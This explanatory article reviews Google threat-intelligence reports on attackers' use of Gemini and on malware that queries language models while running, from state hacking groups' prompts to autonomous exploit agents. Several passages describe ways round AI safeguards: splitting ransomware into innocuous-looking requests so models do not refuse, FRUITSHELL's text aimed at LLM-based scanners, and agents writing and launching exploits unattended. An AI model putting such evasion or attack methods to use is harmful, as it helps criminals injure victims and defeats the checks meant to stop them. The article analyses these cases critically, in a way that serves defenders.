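# Google's reports on the misuse of Gemini and on malware that uses AI

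## What are Google's reports, and how does Google know what it reports?

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks hackers and covert influence campaigns. It combines two older teams: Google's Threat Analysis Group and the intelligence arm of Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, which organizations hire to investigate break-ins. Since January 2025, GTIG has published six reports on how hackers, fraudsters and propagandists use artificial intelligence. The first dealt mainly with Gemini, the name of both Google's large language models and the chatbot that runs on them. Later reports also cover other companies' models and malware that sends requests to a language model while running, a technique GTIG calls "just-in-time" AI.

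Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published the first report in the series, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, on January 29, 2025. It published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* in November 2025 and kept that title for the issues of February, May, September and November 2026.

| Date | Title or subtitle | Material |
|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2025 | *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* | Prompts that known state-backed groups typed into Gemini |
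| November 5, 2025 | *Advances in Threat Actor Usage of AI Tools* | Gemini activity, malware samples, underground forums |
| February 12, 2026 | *Distillation, Experimentation, and (Continued) Integration of AI for Adversarial Use* | The same kinds of material, for the last quarter of 2025 |
| May 11, 2026 | *Adversaries Leverage AI for Vulnerability Exploitation, Augmented Operations, and Initial Access* | Mandiant's investigations, Gemini activity, GTIG's own research |
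| September 8, 2026 | *From Prompting to Autonomy* | Misuse of Gemini and of non-Google tools |
| November 16, 2026 | *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* | Misuse of Gemini and of non-Google tools |

The reports use some terms from the security industry. A threat actor is a person or group that carries out hacking, fraud or covert influence. An advanced persistent threat, or APT, is a government-backed hacking group that spies or sabotages. Many of these groups have numbered names, such as APT42, which is Iranian, and APT28, which is Russian. An information operation, or IO, is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to influence an online audience, for instance through fake accounts that pose as ordinary citizens.

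GTIG also divides a hacking operation into seven stages, and SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* lists them. The attackers study the target (reconnaissance) and prepare a malicious tool (weaponization). They get the tool to the victim (delivery), often by phishing, which means sending a message that tricks someone into opening a file or giving up a password. They use a software flaw to get in (exploitation), plant something that stays on the machine (installation) and control the machine from their own server (command and control). Then they do what they came for, such as copying out files. GTIG found Gemini requests that belonged to every stage.

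### From known hackers to their prompts

For the January 2025 report, GTIG started with hackers it already knew and then looked at what they had typed into Gemini. It tracks state-backed groups by technical signals from the groups and their infrastructure, but it does not name those signals. Defenders generally rely on traces such as a server's address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A trace that others can search for is called an indicator of compromise.

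GTIG then looked for the same signals in activity on Google's own services. Where they matched, it could attribute a stretch of Gemini use to a particular group. Human analysts, with help from language models, then reviewed the prompts to see what the groups were using AI for and whether any of it amounted to a new kind of attack. GTIG does not explain how people and models divided this work, or how often they disagreed.

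The order of these steps matters because most of the prompts look innocent. GTIG described Chinese groups' questions as resembling those of an IT administrator trying to save time. One group wanted help with Impacket, a Python toolkit for working with network protocols. Many people use Impacket legitimately, but GTIG judged this group's purpose malicious because of who was asking. A North Korean group asked for cover letters, average salaries and advice about jobs on LinkedIn, as any job seeker might. GTIG read these requests as probable support for a known scheme in which North Koreans take remote technical jobs under false identities and send the wages home.

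So the findings can be no more reliable than the attributions. If GTIG tied an account to the wrong group, it would treat an ordinary administrator's questions as evidence of espionage. The report gives no error rate for the matching. Some attributions had independent support. For example, one North Korean group asked Gemini about companies it had also targeted in phishing and malware campaigns that Google had earlier detected and disrupted.

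The report covers the Gemini web application, the chatbot that a person opens in a browser, but not the API, the interface through which a program sends requests to a hosted model. Malware that called Gemini directly would therefore have fallen outside its scope. The evidence is also limited to one year. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, a Google spokesperson said that GTIG had done the research over the course of 2024.

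### What GTIG counted

GTIG identified hacking groups from more than 20 countries that had used Gemini. It gives details for only four of those countries.

| Country | Hacking groups (APTs) | Influence groups (IO) | How the use was spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Over 10 | 8 | Heaviest user in both categories; APT42 alone had over 30% of Iranian APT use |
| China | Over 20 | 3 | The pro-China group DRAGONBRIDGE had about three quarters of Chinese IO use |
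| North Korea | 9 | None listed | No shares given |
| Russia | 3 | 4 | One group, KRYMSKYBRIDGE, had half of Russian IO use |

Iranian groups sent three quarters of the prompts that GTIG linked to information operations. China had about twice as many hacking groups as Iran, but Iran's hacking groups used Gemini more. Use was also uneven among groups from the same country. If APT42 accounted for over 30% of the use by Iranian hacking groups, the ten or more others averaged less than 7% each.

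SC Media added up the four APT counts and got more than 40 groups. The full number must be higher, since more than 16 countries that GTIG doesn't name each add at least one group. GTIG also doesn't say what those countries' hackers wanted from Gemini.

None of this ranks countries by danger, because a group only had to use Gemini to be counted. The Russian hacking groups used it little, and mostly in ways that appeared benign to GTIG. Even a year later, John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said in The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding* that national patterns are hard to compare. He said Iran and North Korea took up AI early to deceive people more convincingly, while Chinese groups were developing uses for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

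A bigger gap in the figures is that GTIG gives shares and numbers of groups, but no total of prompts or accounts. APT42's 30% might stand for a few hundred prompts or for many thousands. It is also not clear what GTIG measured for the hacking groups, since it refers to "use" there and to "prompts" only for information operations. Without a total, nobody outside Google can tell whether misuse grew from one report to the next, or how it compares with ordinary traffic. Google is able to count prompts, since GTIG reported in February 2026 that a single campaign to copy Gemini's reasoning ability into another model had used over 100,000 of them.

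### One group at the keyboard

GTIG says the main uses are research, troubleshooting code, and creating and localizing content. APT42, a group that specializes in phishing and is also known as Charming Kitten, is an example of the research and content uses.

According to GTIG, APT42 used Gemini to research individual policy and defense experts, as well as organizations of interest. The group generated text on cybersecurity themes tailored to a US defense organization. It also had messages translated into fluent English, which removes one of the oldest signs of a foreign phishing email. Although the group specializes in phishing, it put most of its effort into researching publicly known software flaws. For example, it asked for a list of the critical vulnerabilities of 2023 and asked about products from Mikrotik, Apereo and Atlassian. It had Gemini explain public material on American aerospace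 systems and on trends in China's defense industry. It also asked for help with a training course on how attack teams can use AI, nominally for a "red team", a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission.

An unnamed Chinese group is a better example of troubleshooting. Its questions were those of someone who is already inside a network and wants to reach more of it. The group asked how to sign a plug-in for Microsoft Outlook and install it silently on every computer in a network. It also asked for code to read Windows event logs remotely, instructions for adding a homemade security certificate to Active Directory (the system that manages accounts and permissions in many corporate networks), and a command to find the addresses of the administrators' computers.

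GTIG classed such help as "productivity gains", its term for doing known tasks faster or in greater volume, and saw no novel capabilities. *Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks* (Lazzaro, 2025) puts that finding in its headline. The wider field uses the term "uplift" for what AI lets an attacker do beyond what the same attacker could do without it. A log of prompts is poor evidence for or against uplift, because it records what APT42 asked and what Gemini answered, but not whether the group sent the email, whether anyone opened it, or how long the group would have needed on its own.

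### Out of Google's view

The method misses any hacker whom GTIG has not identified. A careful group with a fresh account and clean infrastructure looks like any other user, and the most skilled groups are presumably the most able to arrange this. Google also cannot see conversations with other companies' chatbots or with models that people run on their own machines.

GTIG also sees a little activity outside Gemini. It detected members of APT43, a North Korean group, visiting several public chatbots and image generators. Because it could not read their questions there, as it could on Gemini, it could only guess at their purpose from what those tools can do and from the group's history.

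These blind spots matter most for Russia. Russian state hackers are among the most active in the world, yet GTIG found only three Russian groups using Gemini, and they used it little. GTIG called the reasons unclear and offered three guesses. The groups may have avoided Western-controlled platforms to escape monitoring, used AI tools from Russian firms or models on their own machines, or preferred another Western model. In any of these cases, they could have been using AI heavily with little of it appearing in Google's figures. A fourth possibility, which GTIG does not list, is that Russian groups used Gemini from accounts that GTIG failed to recognize.

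Later, in its November 2025 report, GTIG described malware that APT28 was using to collect documents in Ukraine. The malware got its commands from Qwen, a Chinese open model, through the American platform Hugging Face. This matches none of the three guesses exactly, but it shows a Russian group using AI where Gemini's records would never have revealed it. That is a reason not to read the low Russian count as low Russian interest.

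Google's countermeasures also affect what it can see. When GTIG finds misuse, Google disables the accounts and strengthens Gemini's safeguards (refusals, bans, and classifiers, which automatically flag harmful requests). A ban stops the activity on an account, but GTIG can then no longer observe the group there and has to find it again if it comes back.

### Wider sources

The January 2025 report had a short passage on criminals who advertised unrestricted chatbots in underground forums. From November 2025, such material took up much more of the reports. GTIG now searched English- and Russian-language forums for AI tools on sale, and took apart malware samples to see which models they contacted. These samples fill part of the gap left by the web application, because a program that calls a model usually carries its prompts, and often its access key, in its code.

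Prompts could also give GTIG new signals to track. The Iranian group that GTIG calls TEMP.Zagros pasted a whole script into Gemini to get help with it. The script contained the address of the group's control server and the encryption key, and GTIG used both to disrupt the group's broader campaign, beyond its use of Gemini.

By February 2026 GTIG could connect some prompts to what happened next. A group it labels UNC6418 had used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and shortly afterwards GTIG saw it send phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defense sector. A request tied to an attack is much stronger evidence than a list of questions. The link was weaker for Temp.HEX, a Chinese group that compiled information on people in Pakistan. GTIG saw no direct targeting of those people, but it did see a later campaign that included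 similar targets.

The May 2026 report added Mandiant's incident response as a source. Incident response means investigating a break-in at an organization to reconstruct what the intruders did. SecurityBrief describes one such case from the September report, in which attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organization and threatened to release them unless it paid.

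As its sources widened, GTIG also had to rely more on inference. In May 2026 it described criminals who had a working attack on a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. GTIG believed that an AI model other than Gemini had helped to find the flaw and write the attack code. It had no prompts to read, so it relied on the code, which was full of textbook-style explanations and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. GTIG expressed high confidence in its conclusion, but it could not say which model the criminals had used or what they had asked it.

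## How does the malware that uses AI work, and how dangerous was it?

Most malware is sent out with its instructions already written, and every victim gets the same code. Antivirus companies rely on this. Once they have one copy, they can take a signature from it, such as the file's digital fingerprint or a distinctive stretch of code, and their scanners will recognize the next copy.

Just-in-time AI malware replaces some of its instructions with a plain-language request, which it sends to a language model, and then runs the code or commands that come back. The model's output often differs each time, so a signature taken from one infected computer may not match the code on the next. TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (2025) describes how this helps hackers, since defenders who look for specific snippets of code may not notice newly written scripts.

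CivAI's *Google found real examples of AI-powered malware* points out that malware that changes its own code was already common before language models. Using a model to change the code also has limits, because the stored request and the program around it usually stay the same in every copy. Many security products also watch what a program does, and stealing documents looks much the same however the model writes the commands.

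### The five families of November 2025

GTIG listed five malware families in its November 2025 report.

| Family | What it does | Model it calls | Google's status label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control of a computer's command line | None | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Collects documents and system information | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, through Hugging Face | Observed in operations |
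| QUIETVAULT | Steals programmers' access tokens and other secrets | AI tools already on the victim's machine; no model named | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Runs a decoy installer, and has code for rewriting and spreading itself | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Copies out and encrypts files (ransomware) | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, run locally | Experimental |

FRUITSHELL doesn't use AI, but some security tools use a language model to check suspicious code, and FRUITSHELL contains text meant to keep the model from flagging it. GTIG does not say whether this ever worked. That leaves two families that used a model in real operations, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT.

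PROMPTSTEAL is the better documented of the two, because Ukraine described it before Google did. On July 10, 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned of emails circulating among government bodies in the name of a ministry representative. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) calls the attached program LAMEHUG. The program sent Qwen fixed descriptions of tasks and got Windows commands back. These commands recorded the computer's hardware, running processes and network connections, and copied office documents, PDFs and text files into a single folder. The program then uploaded everything to the attackers.

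GTIG names the same model and platform and describes the same kind of theft. It also says the malware posed as an image generator, and CERT-UA found a variant whose file name advertises an uncensored "AI generator". MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attack techniques, treats the two names as referring to one piece of software. The accounts differ mainly in how confidently they attribute the malware to APT28. GTIG does so without qualification, while CERT-UA does so with moderate confidence. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a summary from the agency that oversees CERT-UA, also expresses moderate confidence.

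The AI added little to PROMPTSTEAL. The commands it generated are routine ones that a Windows administrator could write, and the malware's author could have put them straight into the program. Using Qwen varied the wording of the commands, but this carried some risk because the malware runs whatever comes back without checking it. The variety is also limited because the prompts specify a folder with a fixed name for the stolen material, which a defender can watch for. GTIG does not give the number of victims. It found newer samples with better-disguised code and a different way of reaching the attackers' server, so the developers evidently thought the tool was worth more work.

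QUIETVAULT uses AI for a better-suited task, searching a victim's machine for secrets. It first targets the tokens that let programmers into GitHub, where they store code, and NPM, where they share JavaScript packages. It then looks for AI command-line tools already installed on the machine and uses them to search for other secrets. Passwords and keys turn up in files with unpredictable names and formats, so a model may well find some that a fixed search would miss. QUIETVAULT posts what it finds to a public GitHub repository. GTIG does not say how much the AI search added to what was stolen.

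### PROMPTFLUX and the hourly rewrite

None of these programs rewrites itself, and only PROMPTFLUX, which GTIG found in early June 2025, was meant to. It is a dropper (a program that puts other code on a machine) written in VBScript, a scripting language for Windows. It opens a decoy installer so that the user sees something ordinary, while a module named "Thinking Robot" uses an access key stored in the script to request code from Gemini's API that would help it get past antivirus software. The module requests only code, without explanation, so that the script can use the answer directly. The author also chose a model label that always points to the current stable release, so the malware would keep working when Google retired an older model.

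Another version has Gemini rewrite the entire script every hour. The prompt includes instructions to keep the decoy, the access key and the rewriting instructions, so that each copy can produce the next. This version is designed to save the new copy in the Windows Startup folder, so that it runs whenever the user logs in. PROMPTFLUX also tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders.

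Much of this was still a plan. The malware's developer had "commented out" the self-update function, or marked the code so that the computer would skip it, though the script did save Gemini's answers in a log file. Other features were unfinished, and the code limited the number of calls to Gemini. GTIG concluded that PROMPTFLUX was in development or testing and, in its current state, showed no ability to compromise a device or network. However, the summary table in the same report describes regeneration as the malware's "primary capability" without mentioning that the function was off.

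Even with the function enabled, the chain of rewrites would have been fragile, because Gemini would have had to return a complete, working script every hour. GTIG describes no step that tests a new copy before it takes over. A copy with a serious error, or without its key, would have ended the chain.

GTIG did not link PROMPTFLUX to a known group. The file names imitate ordinary software installers and would appeal to a wide range of users, which suggested that a criminal seeking money was behind it. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected to the malware.

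### A prototype mistaken for ransomware

PROMPTLOCK was a research prototype from New York University's engineering school. The researchers uploaded it during testing to VirusTotal, a website that runs files past dozens of antivirus scanners, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. ESET (2025), a Slovak security company, found it there and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Two days later, ESET learned where it came from, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET had said from the start that it had not seen PROMPTLOCK in attacks, and it added a correction on September 3, 2025. GTIG's table, published two months later under a heading about "threat actors" developing new AI capabilities, lists PROMPTLOCK as a proof of concept but doesn't mention the university.

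Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built PROMPTLOCK as research and measured how well it worked in *Ransomware 3.0*. They divided an attack into small tasks. The program surveys the computer, picks out valuable files, chooses whether to encrypt, steal or destroy them, and writes a ransom note. For the coding tasks, it requests a script from a model and runs it. If the script fails, the model gets feedback and tries again. The model receives only one task at a time, worded to look legitimate, so the team needed no special tricks to get around its safeguards. The model still refused some requests. In one test, it would not write code to print the contents of files that might hold private data, and the attack continued without that step.

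The quality of the code depended heavily on the model. The team used two open models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The larger one always wrote correct encryption code. The smaller one, the size that ESET found in its samples, did so in one of the eight cases where its encryption ran. An attacker could adapt the decryption tool to handle most of the mistakes, but a few could leave the encryption weak or make the files unrecoverable, even for a victim who paid. A full attack used about 23,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for), which Raz and colleagues calculated would cost about $0.70 at GPT-5 rates.

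The paper also offers the best evidence that generated code varies. No two scripts were identical, even from the same request on the same machine. Raz and colleagues conclude that this undermines signature-based detection, which is probably true for the scripts. But the program that contains the requests is an ordinary file, and ESET published fingerprints for seven samples of it. The researchers also made the attack easier by assuming that the attacker was already on the computer. Their prototype does not try to gain extra privileges, spread to other machines or evade security software.

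More worryingly, the team's monitoring picked up none of the bursts of activity that often expose ransomware. Ransomware often reads and overwrites huge numbers of files, but the prototype targeted only the valuable ones. Defenders therefore can't assume that monitoring behavior will catch malware that signatures miss. Raz and colleagues suggest planting decoy files, monitoring access to sensitive files and restricting which AI services a network's computers can reach.

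### Weak samples or early signs

*AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025) collected reactions from other security specialists, who found the November list less impressive than the headlines suggested. Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, called the discoveries "pretty minor". He cited the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who argued that PROMPTFLUX has no built-in way to evade antivirus software and relies on Gemini for one, which Gemini can't provide.

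This is a good objection to the version that requests evasion tricks. It has less force against the hourly rewrite, because a script can stop matching an old signature if its code changes enough, even if the changes aren't based on how the scanner works. Still, GTIG describes no way for either version to check whether a change had worked.

The detection figures are harder to interpret. Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4 told O'Flaherty that more than a third of leading scanners detected PROMPTLOCK, and the article says more than half detected QUIETVAULT. Kraemer may have confused PROMPTLOCK with PROMPTFLUX, since he mentions a "development and testing phase", which is how Google described PROMPTFLUX. In any case, "more than a third" could mean that most scanners missed the sample. The figures also date from after ESET and Google had publicized the malware, when antivirus companies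 had had time to add signatures, so they are of little use for estimating how many scanners would have caught it on the first day.

David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro argued that the malware was not much harder to detect than other malware, and that its call to the model could even reveal it. A request to Gemini's API stands out on a network where nobody uses Gemini. It is harder to notice in an office where staff and ordinary software call AI services all day.

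Google had already conceded many of these points. GTIG had labeled two of the five families experimental and said that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a device. It called the technique "an early and significant indicator" of how attackers would use AI. GTIG's Hultquist likewise told O’Flaherty that most of it was experimental but no longer hypothetical, and that it would soon be practical. Weak samples don't refute that forecast, but they are hard to reconcile with other parts of the report, such as its announcement of a "new operational phase" of AI abuse.

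### HONESTCUE

GTIG first saw HONESTCUE, a malware family that was still a prototype, in September 2025 and described it in February 2026. HONESTCUE sends Gemini a fixed request and gets back source code in the programming language C#. It compiles the code and runs it in the computer's memory, so this stage leaves no file for a scanner to inspect. The new code then downloads and starts another piece of malware, which in some samples came from the file servers of the chat service Discord.

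HONESTCUE's requests are harder for a provider to refuse than PROMPTFLUX's, which were openly for help against antivirus software. HONESTCUE's are for a small program that downloads something and runs it, as a software updater does. GTIG acknowledged that the request was not malicious in itself and that, out of context, a model would be unlikely to treat it as malicious.

GTIG suspected that the malware was the work of one person or a small group with limited skills, probably at the proof-of-concept stage. A single VirusTotal account had submitted the samples, which differed from one another in small steps. One of the stored requests is only for a program that prints a greeting, which a developer might use to test the connection. The design also did not always keep the final malware off the disk, since another request is for a program that saves its download to a temporary file before running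 it.

In February 2026, GTIG said that HONESTCUE generates C# code and does not use the model to update itself. In May, it instead described HONESTCUE as malware that prompts Gemini for VBScript techniques to disguise and modify itself. The May wording closely follows GTIG's November 2025 description of PROMPTFLUX, and it conflicts with a table in the same report that lists PROMPTFLUX under modification and HONESTCUE under generating a payload. The May description is probably an editing mistake, and the February account is more reliable because it includes a detailed analysis of the samples.

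### PROMPTSPY

PROMPTSPY, an Android program that ESET discovered in February 2026, uses AI to operate a phone. Android closes apps to free memory, and users swipe them away. Many phones let the user prevent this by locking an app in the list of recent apps. The gesture varies by manufacturer, so a fixed script that works on one phone may fail on another.

PROMPTSPY uses Gemini to work out the gesture. The malware sends the model a text description of the screen, with the label and position of every button, and Gemini returns an action and its coordinates. The malware performs the action through Android's accessibility service, which exists to help people with disabilities use their phones, and sends back a description of the new screen. This repeats until Gemini confirms that the app is locked.

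The conventional parts of PROMPTSPY are more dangerous to the victim than its use of AI. The malware can capture the phone's PIN, place invisible panels over the buttons that would remove it, and let a human operator watch and control the phone remotely. The victim can still uninstall it by restarting the phone in safe mode. ESET had not seen PROMPTSPY on any customer's device and thought it might be a proof of concept. But ESET found both a website that had distributed the app and a fake bank page apparently aimed at users in Argentina, so there may be real victims.

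ESET and Google's GTIG disagree about how much the AI in PROMPTSPY could do. ESET says the malware's author hard-coded the model and the prompt, and that the AI is used only to keep the app running. GTIG noticed that the program stores the goal separately from the general instructions, and inferred that the design could handle other tasks. Both can be right, since a developer could add goals without rebuilding the rest. But GTIG also presents PROMPTSPY as a prime example of attacks that run without human supervision, whereas in the samples ESET analyzed, the model only locks one app in a list and a person does the spying.

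### Who holds the key

When malware depends on a hosted model, the provider can disable its access key, and every copy that uses that key loses its AI functions at once. Sancho told O'Flaherty that Google had already done this, which made new infections ineffective, and he expected the same to happen to later malware. But he spoke as if all five families called Gemini, and only PROMPTFLUX did. PROMPTSTEAL used Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens according to GTIG, so cutting it off was up to Hugging Face.

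PROMPTSPY can keep working after Google disables its Gemini key. ESET found that the malware can receive a key from the attackers' server, and GTIG adds that the attackers can replace the key while the malware is running, without reinfecting the phone. They can change the server addresses in the same way. Defenders can still stop this by taking down the current server before the malware receives a new address, and Google can keep disabling keys as long as it can recognize the malware's requests.

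An attacker can also avoid depending on one provider. Raz and colleagues chose open models partly because cloud companies revoke the keys of customers who ask for ransomware. Nobody can switch off a model on the attacker's own hardware, but the attacker then has to supply the computing power. QUIETVAULT uses the victim's own AI tools. CLOSEDQUORUM, a newer program, queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before it chooses its next action. It can continue if one of the services fails, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), so Google could not stop it just by disabling its Gemini key.

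That leaves more of the work to defenders at the victim's end. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) describes CAIRN, an open-source framework from the security group Cisco Talos for hunting malware that uses AI. McBroom (2026) says in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* that existing tools, which analyze behavior on each computer, already stop AI-written code before it executes. McBroom writes for Palo Alto Networks, which sells such tools. The New York University prototype, which touched only a few valuable files, would be a good test of that claim.

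## Has AI given attackers more than speed?

Google's answer has changed since the series began. In January 2025, GTIG wrote that generative AI was "not yet the game-changer" that some people took it for. AI let attackers work faster and at higher volume, but GTIG saw them doing nothing new.

In its November 2025 report, Google announced a "new operational phase" because it had found malware that called models while running, though it also described this malware as "still nascent". The report also repeatedly classed groups' use of Gemini as a productivity gain rather than a novel capability. These statements are compatible because the first concerns a few pieces of malware and the second concerns everyday use, but they leave very different impressions.

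In February 2026, Google said it had not seen advanced persistent threat (APT) or information operations (IO) actors achieve breakthrough capabilities. Attackers were only "beginning to show interest" in building AI agents. Nine months later, Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described agents that wrote and launched attacks by themselves.

"Breakthrough" and "productivity" are hard to test because AI could help attackers in several ways. It might enable new techniques, make known ones cheaper and faster, or let weak attackers do what only strong ones could do before. A chatbot that taught every petty fraudster to write working ransomware would be a serious change, even if the technique were old and the best groups gained nothing. So a finding of "no novel capabilities" can be correct and still leave out much of what defenders need to know.

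### The criminals' zero-day

In May 2026, GTIG described attackers' "industrial-scale application" of generative models. Its main new case was a zero-day exploit (attack code), the first that GTIG believed had been developed with AI. Prominent cybercriminals had teamed up to plan a mass attack. Their exploit, a Python script, could bypass two-factor authentication (the second check after a password) on a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. GTIG did not name the tool or the criminals.

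To use the script, the attackers would have needed a valid login for every target. That requirement is a real limit, but criminals steal and trade passwords in bulk. Two-factor authentication is meant to stop people from logging in with a stolen password alone, and the exploit would have bypassed it.

Besides the textbook-style explanations and the invented severity score, GTIG pointed to the script's detailed help menus and neat formatting, which are typical of model-written code. It also considered the flaw itself. The tool's developer had contradicted the rule that everyone must pass the second check by writing an exception under which the software trusted the user. Conventional scanners look for crashes and unsafe input handling, so they would not have flagged this code. A language model can infer what the developer meant to enforce and detect the contradiction.

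This is better evidence that AI helped write the exploit than that it helped find the flaw. A person could have spotted the exception and then asked a chatbot to write the script. GTIG argued that models are good at finding this type of flaw, but careful human reviewers find logic errors too. GTIG still had high confidence that AI, though probably not Gemini, had helped with both steps.

GTIG reported the flaw to the tool's maker and worked with them to disrupt the operation, which "may have prevented its use". The case therefore provides no evidence of how well the mass attack would have worked. It also provides little evidence about weak attackers, because these criminals were already prominent.

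GTIG makes a more direct claim of uplift in the same report. It saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and test exploits for them. GTIG judged that this gave the group an arsenal that would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance". The gain is in quantity, though, since a skilled person could do any one of those checks. Other attackers experimented with a plug-in for Anthropic's Claude Code that contains knowledge from more than 85,000 vulnerability cases, which a Chinese bug-reporting platform collected between 2010 and 2016. The plug-in steers the model towards logic errors it might otherwise miss.

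### A campaign in under six hours

Gizmodo quotes GTIG as saying that, by September, attackers had "moved beyond simple prompt-based LLM interactions". The leading example was a theft of login credentials that Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of 2026.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a suspected profit-seeking attacker broke into an organization's cloud infrastructure, then used a coding chatbot, a prompt and instruction files to set up a team of AI agents there. The agents scanned for vulnerable systems and harvested credentials from them. They fixed failures themselves and kept changing the internet addresses they used. Because their traffic came from the compromised organization's cloud, it looked legitimate to the systems they attacked.

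The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours and stole thousands of third-party credentials. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* compares this speed and scale to those of larger groups with more resources. The campaign is the best evidence so far that AI strengthens weak attackers, but it is not conclusive. Someone had prepared the playbooks in advance, and the six hours may not include that work. ITPro's opening also attributes the first break-in to the AI agents, while SiliconANGLE reports that it happened before the attacker had assembled them.

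Criminals were using scripts to scan the internet and collect passwords long before language models. A criminal who uses AI agents should therefore be compared with one who has a good set of scripts, rather than one who types every command by hand. Scripts break in unexpected conditions, and someone has to repair them. The agents took over the repairs, and probably also much of the work of writing the scripts.

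At this point Google still had not seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. But Hultquist was already worried about the pace, and told reporters that criminals would gravitate to attacks that are "faster than we can respond to".

### The exposed server and Stage 5

On November 16, 2026, Google said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived." Its main evidence was a server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet and that hosted a system called exploit_agent.

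The system takes advantage of the fact that a software patch shows where the flaw was. Anyone can compare the code before and after the patch, work out the mistake, and attack computers whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Skilled attackers have done this by hand for many years.

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes how exploit_agent automatically compares versions of popular web applications, looks for the flaw that the patch fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it. Several agents share the work, using models from leading companies and models that run locally. GTIG said that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time".

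The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, small programs that give an attacker remote control of a web server. One script removed rival attackers' webshells. Comments in the code were in Russian, and the victim data suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not attribute the operation to a named group or a state.

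GTIG placed the threat at Stage 5 of a scale that it presents as an "LLM maturity timeline". Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, defines only that stage: AI models carry out "multiple attack lifecycle stages", with at least one human operator involved. (The lifecycle stages are those of a hacking operation, not of the scale.)

This definition implies less autonomy than the slogan. Stage 5 includes a human operator, whereas exploit_agent supposedly had no human in the loop. Both can be true if a person sets up the system, supplies its access keys and then leaves it to run, but then "autonomous" describes only the steps from patch to exploit.

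Otto (2026) goes further in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writing that Google's analysts believe this was the first attack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage. But the sentence he quotes from GTIG covers only finding and exploiting flaws. Neither Otto nor Markovic says whether the agents also ran the password-guessing and webshell scripts, which a person could have used separately.

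It is also unclear how well the system worked. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had successfully attacked. The stolen data shows that the operator had victims, but it does not show that the operator used exploit_agent to break in. A comment in one configuration file calls the system a "pilot", which suggests it was a trial.

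GTIG had other evidence that attackers were using agents in real intrusions. It saw open-source agent frameworks in activity against a US aerospace organization and organizations across Asia, and it found a Chinese group building its own framework, probably for espionage. On November 13, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, a tool for authorized security testing, since at least August against targets in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors, Markovic reports. These cases support the claim that attackers now hand whole stages of an intrusion to AI, but they do not show that such intrusions usually run unattended.

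The date of the announcement can also be misleading, because someone else may have been running a similar system for months. Google had seen no fully autonomous attack as of September and declared a new era in November, and much of that change rests on what was found on one careless operator's server. Google also had a product to sell, since its statement recommended Google AI Threat Defense, a package that finds and fixes flaws. That doesn't make the finding wrong, but it is a reason to give the details from the server more weight than the claim of a new era.

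### How speed became the danger

Hultquist said in November that attackers for the most part were not using groundbreaking methods and were still going after known, unfixed problems, "just with much greater speed and scale". GTIG had found something close to this in January 2025, but by November it was the reason for alarm.

The change makes sense given what AI was speeding up. In the first report, it helped people write emails, look up flaws and repair scripts, and the attack then went ahead at a human pace. By November 2026, it was speeding up the writing of exploits. Once a patch is out, defenders have to install it before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw. A company that needs ten days to install a patch is safe if attackers need three weeks to write an exploit. If a system like exploit_agent can write the same exploit in one day, the company is exposed for nine days.

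Productivity gains for attackers can be harmful. A large enough gain in speed can defeat a defense that depends on attackers being slow. Scale matters too, because a person can study only a few patches at a time, while a system can monitor many applications at once.

The work can also be cheap for attackers because their victims pay for it. Google found criminals who broke into companies' cloud accounts and ran AI systems there. Matthews reports that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and that the worst cases reached $1 million in total. ITPro reports that a Chinese group, UNC6508, similarly used compromised cloud systems to host its own model during a campaign against US medical facilities.

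The automated attacks still have weaknesses. GTIG said that the agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" because they leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Their exploits also often fail. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto said most of them did not work and were probably AI-generated. Defenders still have to spend time finding out which exploits work.

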